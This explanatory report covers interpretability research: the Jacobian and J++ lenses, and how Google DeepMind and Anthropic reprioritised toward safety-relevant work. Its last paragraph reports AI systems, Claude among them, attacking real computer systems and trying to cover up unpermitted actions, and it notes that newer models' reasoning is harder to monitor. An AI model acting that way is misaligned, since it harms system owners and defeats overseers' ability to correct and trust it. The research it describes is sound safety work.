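The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic also introduced in 2026, translates an activation into individual words without a dictionary of learned features. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that shows how small changes in one vector change another vector the model computes from it. The lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one fixed matrix per layer, which is used to turn an activation into scores for words.

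The lens translates an activation with a single multiplication, so researchers can calculate exactly how much any direction in the activation contributes to a word's score, which they can't do with an NLA. Because the lens uses average slopes, it reflects how an activation tends to affect later parts of the model, whereas an SAE learns only to rebuild the activation. But the lens is limited to single words, and an average slope may be wrong for a particular prompt.

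One outlier can also distort the average. If the slopes at three positions are 0.9, 1.1 and −8, the average is −2, even though two of them are close to 1. An October 2026 update from Anthropic describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards groups that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, such as an unstated step between question and answer.

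### How two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then made them a lower priority. In its December 2025 post, the team says it had measured progress by how well SAEs rebuild activations with few features, and that it learned more once it tried them on practical tasks. It considers SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it.

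The post also describes a wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI and checks its progress on tasks with measurable results. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. The post describes more ambitious work as "one bet among several" and doesn't call for an end to it.

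*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this standard will select the wrong research. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and if the results must also beat methods that ignore the internals, the surviving work will be whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Google DeepMind's post already addresses part of this objection by counting tests of understanding as valid tasks, such as whether researchers who don't know a model's hidden goal can discover it.

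Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

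One reason Lindsey gives is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another is the growing need to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and finding out why often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted.
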